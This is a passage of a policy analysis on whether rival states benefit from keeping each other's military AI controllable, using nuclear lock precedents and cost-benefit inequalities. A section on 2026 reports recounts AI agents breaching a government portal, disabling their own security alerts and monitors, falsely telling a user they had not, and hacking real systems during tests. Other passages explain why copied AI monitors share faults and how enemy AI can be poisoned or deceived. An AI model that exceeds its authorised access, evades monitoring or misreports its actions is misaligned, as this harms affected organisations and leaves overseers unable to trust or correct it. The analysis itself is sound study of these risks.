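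The main difference between military AI and a contagious pathogen is who gets hurt in an accident. A malfunctioning patrol vessel hurts the people near it, and other countries may be unharmed unless the incident leads to a war. Software that copies itself is an exception. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. A faulty AI cyberweapon could spread the same way, and its owner would then have as much reason as anyone to want it contained.

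Laboratories are a better model than weapon locks for the parts of a weapon that have civilian equivalents. The patrol vessel has to avoid collisions, like every ferry, so civilian engineers from both countries could work openly on how uncrewed ships predict other ships' movements, though not as openly on how the vessel decides to fire. Work on prediction might have helped in the strait, where the vessel mistook a turn for an attack.

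## What changes when the weapon is an AI system

A nuclear warhead does nothing until somebody arms it or an accident damages it. Military AI includes systems that have little in common with a warhead or one another, so the nuclear precedent fits some much better than others. The table compares a warhead with three kinds of military AI: a battlefield autonomous weapon, such as the patrol vessel in the strait; AI in the warning and command systems for nuclear forces; and a highly capable *AI agent* for cyber operations. An agent is a program, usually based on a large language model, that carries out a long task by itself and chooses its own steps.

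| | Nuclear warhead | Battlefield autonomous weapon | AI in nuclear warning or command | AI agent for cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one accident | Up to the loss of a city | Usually a few deaths | Up to a nuclear war | From almost none to worldwide disruption |
| How often it operates | Hardly ever | Daily | Constantly | Constantly, in many copies |
| Can control be a separate part? | Yes | For firing, but not for recognising targets | Partly, through people and other sensors | Only weakly |
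| Can outsiders see a fault? | Rarely | When it attacks something | Hardly ever | Often not, even afterwards |
| States that have it | Nine | Many, with no agreed count | Nine at most | Few can build the best, but more can buy or copy them |
| Does the nuclear reasoning transfer? | | Partly | Fully | Hardly |

### Harm and frequency

The patrol vessel can kill a ship's crew by mistake but can't destroy a city as a warhead can. But its software makes decisions all day, while a warhead may spend decades in storage. Suppose a navy has 500 such vessels, and the software on each judges 200 times a day whether a nearby craft is attacking. That is 100,000 judgements a day across the fleet. The Pentagon accepts a one-in-a-million chance that a severe accident will set off a warhead. If one in a million of the software's judgements were wrong, the fleet would make a dangerous mistake every ten days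 on average.

Frequent use also gives the owner evidence of how often the system makes errors. After about three million judgements without an error, a navy can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below one in a million. This fleet would make that many judgements in a month, but the error rate in a month of calm traffic is a poor guide to the error rate in a crisis.

The owner of a nuclear warning system can collect evidence of its reliability only slowly. Even after ten years without a false alarm, the true rate could still be about one every three years. And no one has records of a real nuclear missile attack on which to train or test the software.

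Cyber agents' mistakes vary most in how much harm they do, because the harm depends on whose network the agent enters. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), members of an unofficial US-China dialogue warn that AI might disrupt one side's nuclear control network or begin a cyberattack on a military's behalf. Leaders in Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to judge whether the other side had attacked on purpose.

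### Fitting a lock, and seeing whether it works

A permissive action link (PAL) can be a separate part because it interrupts a circuit that the warhead needs in order to arm. The circuit that fires the patrol vessel's gun is similar, and a navy can install simple hardware there to block firing outside a set area. But no added part will enable the vessel to distinguish a turn from an attack, because that ability belongs to the same trained model that finds its targets.

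In nuclear warning, people and independent sensors provide most of the protection against a mistaken launch. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov could compare a satellite alarm with ground radar. If one AI system had combined the satellite and radar data into a single summary for him, he could not have checked one against the other.

Cyber agents are the hardest of the three to control with a separate part. An owner can limit the networks an agent can reach and run another program to monitor it, but these barriers are also mostly software, and a military cyber agent's job is to get past such barriers. Unlike a warhead, the agent could use the skills it needs for its job to defeat its own controls.

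Andrew Fishberg, a robotics researcher at MIT, argues that AI doesn't fit the traditional methods of arms control. In a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank CSIS, he points out that algorithms have no isotopic signature, that data centres are hard to monitor, and that people can copy or alter software instantly. These are serious problems for counting a rival's AI weapons, but they matter less for judging whether the weapons are controllable. Inspectors could never judge that from outside a nuclear warhead either, because radiation may reveal nuclear material but doesn't show whether the warhead has a lock.

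A bigger change is that an AI system's own operators may not see a fault in it. A technician can test a coded switch with right and wrong codes, but a model can pass every test and still fail in a situation the testers left out. Its owner may also update it overnight, so a rival's knowledge of how it behaves can quickly go out of date.

### How many states, and what transfers

Nine states have nuclear weapons, so at most nine can put AI into nuclear command. There is no agreed count of states with autonomous weapons, partly because governments define them differently. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. They add that states too small to train their own advanced models can now license them from companies, and that openly available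 models give armed groups new abilities.

The kind of help that is practical depends on how many states own the weapon. Nine states form 36 pairs, while 60 would form 1,770. Most of those pairs will never confront each other, but the ones that might are too numerous to reach through private conversations like those of 1963, whereas a published test standard could reach them all.

The reasoning about nuclear weapons applies fully to AI in nuclear command. The weapons, their owners and the possible harm are the same, and a false warning raises the chance of an unintended attack just as a disobedient officer does. The means of control changes, because a coded lock won't stop a president from ordering an attack in response to a false alarm.

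The existing promises cover only part of this problem. Fishberg divides nuclear command and communications into five standard functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them. In 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which covers only decision-making. A person can make that decision freely and still rely on an AI system's mistaken account of what is happening.

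Fishberg wants guarantees about a system's worst behaviour before anyone uses it for such work, because good average performance is not enough. Researchers can already prove that some kinds of AI system will not fail under standard operating conditions. But someone has to specify those conditions, and the sunlight that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983 might not have been among them.

Nuclear command may also be the easiest of the three areas for states to agree on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Even so, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that states might agree on AI in the nuclear domain more readily than on other AI or nuclear questions. Perry World House has started a project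 to find measures that China and the United States might accept.

The nuclear reasoning partly applies to battlefield weapons. A single accident does limited direct damage, so a rival cares mainly about how often accidents happen and whether one might escalate. Recall procedures and limits on firing are similar enough to locks on nuclear weapons that states can discuss them in much the same way. Target recognition is different because improving it also makes the weapon better at fighting.

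This reasoning offers little guidance on how one state could help another control its cyber agents. The controls are hard to separate from the agent and hard to check, and they may not survive copying, since whoever takes a copy can remove them. A state still has a strong interest in its rival's agents being controllable, because a runaway agent could spread as NotPetya did.

### A system that acts against its operators

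Accidents, intruders and disobedient officers can all set off a nuclear weapon. The warhead itself never works around its operators, but a capable AI system might. It could pursue a goal in a way they would have forbidden, hide what it had done, or interfere with their attempts to stop it. Loss of control is therefore a fourth reason to want a rival's military AI to be controllable, alongside safety, security and use control. It adds a term to the gain from better control, built like the other three:

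$$\Delta p_{\text{loss}}\,H_{\text{loss}}$$

Rivals' interests align more closely on keeping military AI controllable than on preventing unauthorised use of weapons, because unauthorised use often benefits someone. A colonel who attacks without orders may want a war that his government is trying to avoid. If he captures something valuable, his government may decide to keep it. The other side's intelligence service may hope to recruit such an officer.

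An AI system outside anyone's control serves no state, because neither its owner nor the enemy can direct it. Bucknall and colleagues observe that rivals already cooperate against dangers that no state can manage alone, such as international crime. They think a state could share a method that reliably stopped AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, if the method lowered the overall risk and revealed no sensitive information. Politicians could defend sharing it as protection against a common danger, as with nuclear terrorism.

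Adversaries have a weaker shared interest in keeping a military AI system controllable if its failures would harm only the state that owns it. A government might be pleased if its enemy's logistics software began sabotaging the enemy's supply lines, but it would have less reason to be pleased if the software could spread or also had access to missiles. The shared interest is therefore strongest for systems whose failures nobody can expect to stay inside one country.

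Loss of control also weakens the comparison with weapon locks. A permissive action link stops people without the code from using a weapon, and its designers can assume that the weapon will not help an intruder. An AI system may already have valid credentials, because it needs them for its work. It may also act wrongly only after a commander has properly released it, when a code no longer restricts it.

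The two-person rule has a similar weakness when AI systems replace people. Suppose one AI monitor misses one bad action in 100. Two independent monitors would both miss only one in 10,000. But if the second is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, the pair still misses one in 100. If the monitors are also copies of the system they watch, they may share the fault that caused the bad action.

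Physical locks keep some of their value. An AI system that took over the computers at a missile base would still need codes to arm the warheads, as long as nobody had stored the codes on those computers. This is a new reason to use locks on nuclear weapons. Locks are less useful for a cyber agent, because the only physical circuits to interrupt are the power and network connections of the machines it runs on.

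### What developers reported in 2026

On June 19, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. Its task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

News of OpenAI's Medicare breach reached the Australian government slowly, according to documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review that covered billions of runs. The company told the Australian agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for about a day and a half, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine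 days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

In October, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the system that monitors them. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases. On October 3, an agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. In another case, discovered on October 6, an agent removed a monitor from a program and then falsely told its user that it had not. Both agents had treated routine instructions as permission. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. It did not count the incidents among its most severe, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

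Anthropic published a similar account of its Claude models on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or obtained data that a site had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The administration responded with a reporting mandate, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

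Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than four incidents it had assessed in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found two recurring faults. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search missed the relevant records.

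In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and its cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

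These reports do not give a single rate of misbehaviour. In a wider search of about 481 million records, Anthropic found no further incidents as severe as the four it already knew about, but many of those records came from work with no internet connection. The British testers gave a very capable model both a reason to break into computers and a way to reach real ones, and it overstepped in about a fifth of the runs.

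### From civilian agents to military ones

A military cyber unit would deliberately recreate much of the British exercise, because it would want a capable agent with access to foreign networks and would have to remove any safeguard that prevented hacking. The civilian record therefore applies most directly to military cyber agents. It shows that a capable agent may go beyond its assigned targets without being asked, and that its own report is poor evidence of what it did.

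We can learn much less from the record about the patrol vessel, because software that only classifies images and radar tracks doesn't plan long tasks or decide what to do about its monitors. Its most likely failures are familiar ones, such as mistaking a turn for an attack. This would change if the navy put a general-purpose agent in charge of the vessel's mission. Mishra and colleagues note that leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, have dropped their bans on military use, so the models inside civilian agents may also end up in military ones.

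For a rival, OpenAI's delay in telling Australia may be more worrying than the breach. India took two days to admit that it had fired a missile into Pakistan, whereas OpenAI needed 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, even though it had detailed records and was dealing with a friendly government. If an agent entered a nuclear command network, the victim could not wait that long for an explanation. A military might watch its agents more closely than OpenAI did, but secrecy would make it slower to admit what it found.

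In the reported civilian cases, the agents mostly went too far while pursuing tasks people had given them, which doesn't show that military systems will turn on their commanders. Several cases happened in tests that lacked the normal safeguards, and the developers eventually found them. But the public knows about these cases largely because two American companies and a British institute chose to publish them. Armed forces seldom publish such reports, so the lack of known military cases is only weak evidence that there have been none.

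### Whether the danger is too speculative

One objection is that loss of control is too speculative to guide defence policy. No military is known to have suffered a serious case, and defence ministries have more evidence about jamming, hackers and misidentified targets, which they already have to deal with. Since nobody can estimate $\Delta p_{\text{loss}}$, an advocate can justify almost any policy by assuming a large enough $H_{\text{loss}}$. AI companies may also exaggerate what their products can do. In December 2025, Fishberg called many claims about AI overhyped and was equally sceptical of predictions of catastrophe and utopia.

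One reply is that the milder form of the danger has already occurred. The Medicare agent went beyond its operators' intentions, and they learned of it too late to stop it. That meets the definition of loss of control, even though the agent did little damage. There is much less evidence for a catastrophic loss of control, but governments do guard against disasters that have not yet happened. Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 even though, as far as anyone knows, no officer had ever fired a nuclear weapon without authority.

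People who doubt the hype can still want strict rules. Fishberg, one such skeptic, proposes extending the taboo on nuclear weapons to AI that nobody can verify.

A government should demand more evidence of a risk before adopting measures that require a greater sacrifice. Hardware that cuts off a weapon's gun, logs that the weapon cannot alter and a tested way to recall it also protect against hackers and ordinary faults. A navy therefore has good reason to install them even if it thinks loss of control is very unlikely. It also has good reason to discuss them with a rival if it can do so without revealing how its weapons fight. The sceptics have a much better case against giving a rival sensitive research, or giving up a useful weapon, solely because an AI system might one day turn against its operators.

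## Wanting a rival's weapons safe and wanting them ineffective

A weapon that hits only what its commanders choose is safer for bystanders but deadlier in a war. Better software on the patrol vessel would have spared the supply ship in the strait, but it would also help the vessel sink warships, so the other country has reason both to want it and to fear it. Some controls avoid most of this tradeoff because they make a weapon safer without making it fight better.

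### Which controls add fighting power

A *blocking measure* only prevents unwanted use. A *performance measure* prevents some unwanted use and also improves the use its owner wants. The difference would show if the rival deliberately started a war. Its commanders would send out the lock codes and widen the area in which their vessels may fire, so these two blocking measures would add little to the damage. The commanders would leave accurate target recognition, a performance measure, switched on because it would be helping them win.

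| Measure | What it prevents in peacetime | What it adds in a deliberate war |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Firing without an order | Almost nothing |
| Recall | Attacks that continue after orders change | Little |
| Limit on area or time | Attacks in the wrong place or too late | Nothing, since the owner can change the limit |
| Accurate target recognition | Attacks on bystanders | More hits on real targets |
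| Resistance to jamming | Weapons that nobody can call back | Weapons that keep receiving orders to attack |
| Resistance to deception | Attacks on wrongly identified objects | Fewer shots wasted on decoys |

If a state helped a rival with target recognition, the rival would very probably use that help in fighting. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that China's army published in 2023 and 2024. The army sought AI for command, surveillance and targeting, among other purposes.

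The owner of a weapon will often refuse the changes that suit outsiders best, such as making the patrol vessel hold fire whenever its link fails, but would gladly accept better target recognition. A lock is unusual because the rival's leaders want it and outsiders lose little when those leaders get it.

Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is harder to classify. A warship or aircraft sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly craft's transponder replies with the correct code. A craft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. Better IFF mostly prevents friendly fire, such as the American Patriot batteries' shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003. A rival gains almost nothing from this in peacetime and would be worse off for it in a war, so it has little reason to help.

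A state has reason to help its rival's software recognise civilians. Airliners and large merchant ships broadcast their identity, and a weapon that checks for these broadcasts before firing is safer for foreign crews and hardly any better at sinking warships. The check is far from complete protection. The Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 was transmitting a civilian code, and the rules on ship broadcasts exempt naval supply ships. But two navies could discuss how their software should treat such signals without revealing how it finds warships.

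A radio link that resists jamming lets a weapon's owner recall it, but also send it new targets. Engineers can partly separate the two functions because a stop order is short enough to send slowly. A radio resists jamming by spreading its signal over a wide band, and slower messages benefit more. On a link 10 megahertz wide, spreading gives video at 5 million bits per second an advantage over the jammer of only about 2 to 1, compared with about a million to 1 for a stop order sent at 10 bits per second. A state could therefore help its rival build a robust channel for stop orders without sharing what it knows about robust video links. The rival would want to build the channel itself, though, because anyone who could forge a stop order could disarm its fleet.

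### When helping pays

The earlier inequality, $(p_0-p_1)H > qG$, gives a condition for helping when all the probabilities are per year. The example below applies it to a warhead lock and to better target recognition for an armed drone. One unit of harm is the damage from one mistaken drone attack on a ship of the helper's. The lock's figure for added damage accounts for the possibility that the rival will keep more warheads ready because it trusts its locks.

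| | Warhead lock | Drone target recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the yearly chance of unintended harm | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Harm to the helper | 1,000 | 1 |
| **Expected gain per year** | **1** | **0.02** |
| Yearly chance of war | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Damage the improvement adds in a war | 5 | 20 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **0.05** | **0.2** |
| Should the state help? | Yes | No |

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion about the lock holds even if they change a lot. Helping would be a mistake only if the chance of war exceeded 20 per cent a year, or if the lock were nearly useless and lowered the chance of an unauthorised attack by less than one in 20,000.

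The drone result is less secure because it assumes that a mistaken attack only damages one ship. Suppose each mistake also has a small chance of starting a war that would do the helper 500 units of harm. If that chance is just under 2 per cent, the expected gain from better recognition rises to 0.2, which offsets the expected loss from making the drones deadlier. Anyone who thinks one accident in 50 would lead to war should therefore favour helping with target recognition. A risk that high is plausible for drones patrolling a disputed strait during a crisis, but much less so for drones guarding a depot far inland.

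Accuracy can also spare the helper's civilians, because an accurate missile aimed at an airfield is less likely to hit the town beside it. The 20 units should therefore be the extra military losses minus the civilian losses that accuracy avoids. In this example, the net figure would have to fall below 2 for helping to be worthwhile, and few defence ministries would believe it was that low.

Whether a state benefits from helping its rival improve a weapon depends little on whether the rival would soon make the improvement anyway. If American help gave China a better recognition system two years early, the United States would have a lower accident risk but face deadlier drones for the same two years. The benefit and the harm shrink together, so the stakes are smaller but the answer is the same.

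### If helping changes the chance of war

So far, $q$ has stayed fixed. If help raises the yearly chance of war by $d$ (or lowers it, in which case $d$ is negative), and a war costs the helper $W$ even without the improved weapon, then helping pays only if

$$(p_0-p_1)H > qG + d\,(W+G).$$

Because war does so much damage, even a tiny $d$ can outweigh everything else. With $W$ at 500, the lock stops being worth sharing if sharing it raises the chance of war from 1 per cent to about 1.19 per cent. The drone software becomes worth sharing if sharing it lowers the chance to about 0.965 per cent. Nobody can measure differences that small, so a confident answer in either direction depends on an assumption about how help affects the rival's decisions.

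Helping a rival make its weapons safer might make war less likely if engineers who work together can explain an accident to each other quickly. But the *stability-instability paradox* suggests that it could also make war more likely. States that feel safe from nuclear war may fight conventional wars more readily because they don't expect them to turn nuclear. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) developed this logic in a simple model and tested it on a new dataset of nuclear capabilities. Several of their measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher chance of conventional conflict.

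Their evidence concerns the balance between nuclear arsenals, and a lock changes that balance only indirectly. A lock would make conventional war more likely only if leaders had been holding back partly for fear that some officer might fire a nuclear weapon without orders. Even then, the wars would be conventional and probably less harmful. With $W$ at 50, the lock would have to raise the chance of war from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent before it did more harm than good. The paradox is therefore a reason for caution about sharing locks, but its effect would have to be strong to reverse the answer.

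### Condemn, strike or assist

Political scientists analysed a similar choice in the 1990s, when American officials feared that North Korea would build nuclear weapons. Policies meant to stop a country from getting such weapons also deny it materials and expertise, so a country that defies them is more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal. In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) used a series of formal models to study how the United States should respond. It can strike the new nuclear state's weapons, condemn the state and hope to persuade it to disarm, or give up on disarmament and help make the arsenal safe.

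In their models, the best option depends on three things:

- **American preferences.** The United States may be a "purist" about the spread of nuclear weapons or a "pragmatist".
- **The new nuclear state.** It may be large or small, friendly or hostile, and more or less willing to take risks.
- **How far it has got.** The state may not yet have a weapon, may have one but not have deployed it, may be deploying its weapons, or may have deployed them fully.

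Feaver and Niou model dealings with a small enemy such as North Korea as a signalling game, in which each government acts partly to influence what the other believes about it. They look for equilibria, outcomes in which neither side would do better by changing its strategy alone. Each government tries to bring about the equilibrium it prefers. North Korea prefers one in which the United States never attacks, whatever type of government it has, while the United States prefers one in which North Korea never deploys, whatever type it is.

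This suggests that assistance has a drawback the simple inequality leaves out. If North Korea expects American help with safety once it has deployed its weapons, it has less reason to fear deploying them. Offering help can therefore make deployment more likely, even if the offer makes sense once the weapons are deployed.

The same three factors make a stronger case for helping a hostile great power that already has a full arsenal. A strike would invite retaliation, condemnation won't remove weapons that have been in service for decades, and an offer of help can't encourage a deployment that has already happened. That leaves assistance as the pragmatic option. But the rival's hostility and size also make $G$ large, so the case for helping with blocking measures is much stronger than the case for helping with accuracy. Military AI may never reach the last of the four phases, because the rival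 keeps replacing its software. An offer to make today's version safer may encourage the rival to field the next one sooner.

Benson and Wen (2012) point out in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* that Feaver and Niou do not model ambiguity, where outsiders can't tell whether a state has armed itself. In Benson and Wen's model, a powerful state may attack a possible nuclear state or pay it to give up its weapons. The powerful state is more willing to pay when inspectors can check, because it is then less likely to waste its money. A state that gave its rival a recall system for armed drones would have the same worry, because it probably couldn't see whether the rival had installed it.

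In the same year as Feaver and Niou, four American military officers on fellowships at Harvard made the practical case for assistance in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996). They would have offered help only after a state had acquired nuclear weapons and other options had failed. This help could consist of technical work on warhead safety, training for the people who guard the weapons, and advice on command and control. The officers expected critics to object that the policy would encourage proliferation, break treaties or reveal American secrets, but argued that the United States had overcome such problems before.

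Frketic and the other officers also hoped that assistance would give the United States leverage to later slow or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet case does not support this hope, because the United States gained no say in how Soviet leaders used what they learned about locks. The officers were thinking mainly of new nuclear states with small arsenals, which the United States could easily defeat in a conventional war. The United States has more to lose by improving the weapons of a country that might defeat it.

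### Deceiving an enemy's AI

Armed forces put far more thought into making enemy AI fail than into making it safe. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red force set out decoy guns and equipment that imitated the signals of real units. The Blue force, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired on the decoys and seemed to wipe out Red's artillery, but its fire revealed its own positions. The controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had lost more than half of its firing units.

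Chinese military writers divide "counter-AI warfare" into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. An attack on data might use coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors, or add corrupted examples to the enemy's training data. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in how a model makes decisions, for instance by making it run fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power can include bombing or hacking data centres, or flooding the area with electromagnetic noise that ties up the enemy's processors.

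Others share China's interest in this. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, urges Americans to confound Chinese systems, and an essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that Australia needs ways to counter an adversary's AI. The United States also funds research on defending models against deception and finding hidden flaws in them, and Defense One recommends building on that research.

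Preparing for deception can make a military's own weapons safer. China's army newspaper has warned commanders against depending too much on AI, and Chinese officers practise spotting and overruling its bad advice. This training is meant to help beat foreign armies, but it could also protect foreign ships, because an officer who has learned to doubt the AI may doubt it when it classifies a supply ship as an attacker.

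The danger to outsiders depends largely on how long an induced fault lasts. An inflatable decoy fools a drone only while the decoy is in view, and it leaves the drone's software unchanged. Jamming ends when the jammer is switched off, although a weapon may do damage while nobody can recall it. Corrupted training data is much worse because the fault stays in the software in peacetime without the owner knowing, and it may appear in situations the saboteur never considered.

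Deception can also cause accidents by changing how the enemy sets up its weapons. If one side disguises missile boats as trawlers, the other may set its software to classify trawlers as threats more readily, and could then sink a real trawler. The laws of war allow decoys and camouflage but, partly for this reason, forbid combatants to pose as civilians in order to attack.

A state can apply the help-or-not condition in reverse to decide whether to plant a lasting fault in a rival's system. The fault is worth planting if the chance of war times the damage it would prevent exceeds the added chance of an accident times the accident's harm. Suppose the yearly chance of war is 0.01. A fault in the rival's drones would prevent 20 units of damage in a war, an expected gain of 0.2. It would also raise the yearly chance of a mistaken attack by 0.02, and if such an attack does 1 unit of harm, the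 expected loss is 0.02, so sabotage looks worthwhile. A fault in the rival's nuclear warning system would prevent 100 units of damage, an expected gain of 1. But if it raises the yearly chance of a disastrous false alarm by 0.005, and that alarm would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 5, so the state should leave that system alone.

As before, the drone result reverses if about one accident in 50 would lead to war. It also leaves out the risk that the rival will find a hidden fault in its weapons and conclude that an attack is coming, since saboteurs usually intend to use the faults they plant.

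### Threatening a rival's AI projects

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter states from building *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It argues that if one state comes close, others will disable the project, and that the expectation of this should discourage anyone from trying. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

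Their argument challenges the idea that a state should want its rival's AI to be controllable. If the rival loses control of a superintelligence, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Let $c$ be the chance that the rival keeps control, $L$ the harm to others if it doesn't, and $D$ the harm if it does. The expected harm is then

$$(1-c)\,L + c\,D.$$

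If $L$ and $D$ are equal, raising $c$ doesn't change the expected harm, because it only replaces one disaster with another that is just as bad. If $L$ is 1,000 and $D$ is 500, raising $c$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the expected harm from 750 to 550. Most governments should think $L$ is larger, since a loss of control might kill everyone and domination probably would not. So if nobody can stop a rival's project, they should want the rival to keep control of it. They would much prefer that the project not succeed, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues want.

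The sabotage would start with spying. If that was not enough, insiders might tamper with a model's weights or training data, and hackers might quietly degrade its training so that it performed poorly. More openly, a state could hack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. They want states to tell each other in advance how such attacks would escalate, to build large data centres away from cities, and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

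*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, which it calls the "Threat of Sabotage", and likewise lists fear of a rival's misaligned AI among the possible motives. Both works suggest such a standoff may arise by default. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks was more careful about timing, saying he was describing where the world might be later, not how China thought at the time.

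The threat of sabotage could make AI projects more dangerous before it stopped any of them. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, formal work on nuclear weapons suggests that when an adversary gets better at finding and striking a country's facilities, that country can end up seeking the weapons after all. A government that expects sabotage may similarly hide its AI project, rush it and let fewer outsiders test the result.

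Covert sabotage can also backfire if the damaged system goes into use. The saboteur wants to make the system less capable without weakening the controls on it, but interfering with training may do both. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which gives saboteurs cover. It also means that saboteurs can't predict what their interference will produce. Cutting off a data centre's power carries less of this risk because it stops the training and leaves no flawed model that looks finished, but it is much more obviously an attack.

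### Assisting and sabotaging at the same time

The condition allows a state to help with one system and sabotage another. It might encourage its rival to put locks on warheads while training to fool the rival's drones with decoys. States already combine competition and cooperation in this way. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the United States views its relations with Russia and China mainly as competition but also aims to cooperate with both on nuclear risks. The United States told the Soviet Union about weapon locks and later planned attacks on the Soviet command that would have issued the unlock codes.

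Hendrycks also expects rivals to cooperate on some dangers. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he said that superpowers would have good reason to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help make biological weapons. But he thought that securing AI companies against foreign governments would take years, hurt their competitiveness and make the standoff less stable. A state that relies on the threat of sabotage wants its rival's laboratories to keep out thieves while still letting in the state's own spies. Such a laboratory is hard to build, since a flaw that lets in spies will often let in thieves too.

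Sabotage makes some kinds of help impossible. A government that knows its rival corrupts training data won't install the rival's testing software, however good it is. But it can still use a rival's idea if its own engineers can check it and build it from scratch, such as a separate circuit that stops a gun from firing outside a set area. The Soviet Union received roughly this kind of help in 1963, and a published standard for testing recall systems would work the same way.

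The faults themselves are harder to separate from the help. Suppose an intelligence agency has hidden a flaw in the patrol vessel's software, and the flaw causes the vessel to fire on a supply ship from the agency's own country. The rival truthfully says it did not order the attack. Few people in the victim's government know about the sabotage, so its diplomats may demand an explanation that only their own spies can give. If the two countries have agreed to share sensor logs after an accident, the rival's engineers may use the logs to find the flaw. The rival will then have reason to suspect every other weapon that runs the same software, and to wonder whether the help it accepted was part of the sabotage.

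## Whether safer weapons are deployed more boldly

A government that trusts its weapons may put more of them into service. The chance of unintended harm under better controls, $p_1$ in the earlier inequality, depends on both how many weapons the rival keeps ready and how safe each one is, so $p_1$ can exceed $p_0$ even if each weapon is safer. Economists use the term *risk compensation* when people or states take more risks because a protective measure makes each risk smaller. They have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly with evidence from cars.

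### Peltzman and the seat belt

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about a fifth higher without such devices.

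Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, checked this against the death figures. He used data from before the rules to estimate how many people would have died each year without them, then compared the estimates with the actual deaths. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls that his research assistant could not find any benefit.

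Peltzman reasoned that a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to drive carefully. The national figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and more non-fatal accidents had occurred. He concluded that less careful driving had cancelled out almost all of the gain. His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) puts part of this more cautiously, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

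Most later researchers found a smaller effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the effect was large enough to leave new safety rules with only a modest net benefit, but their estimate was imprecise.
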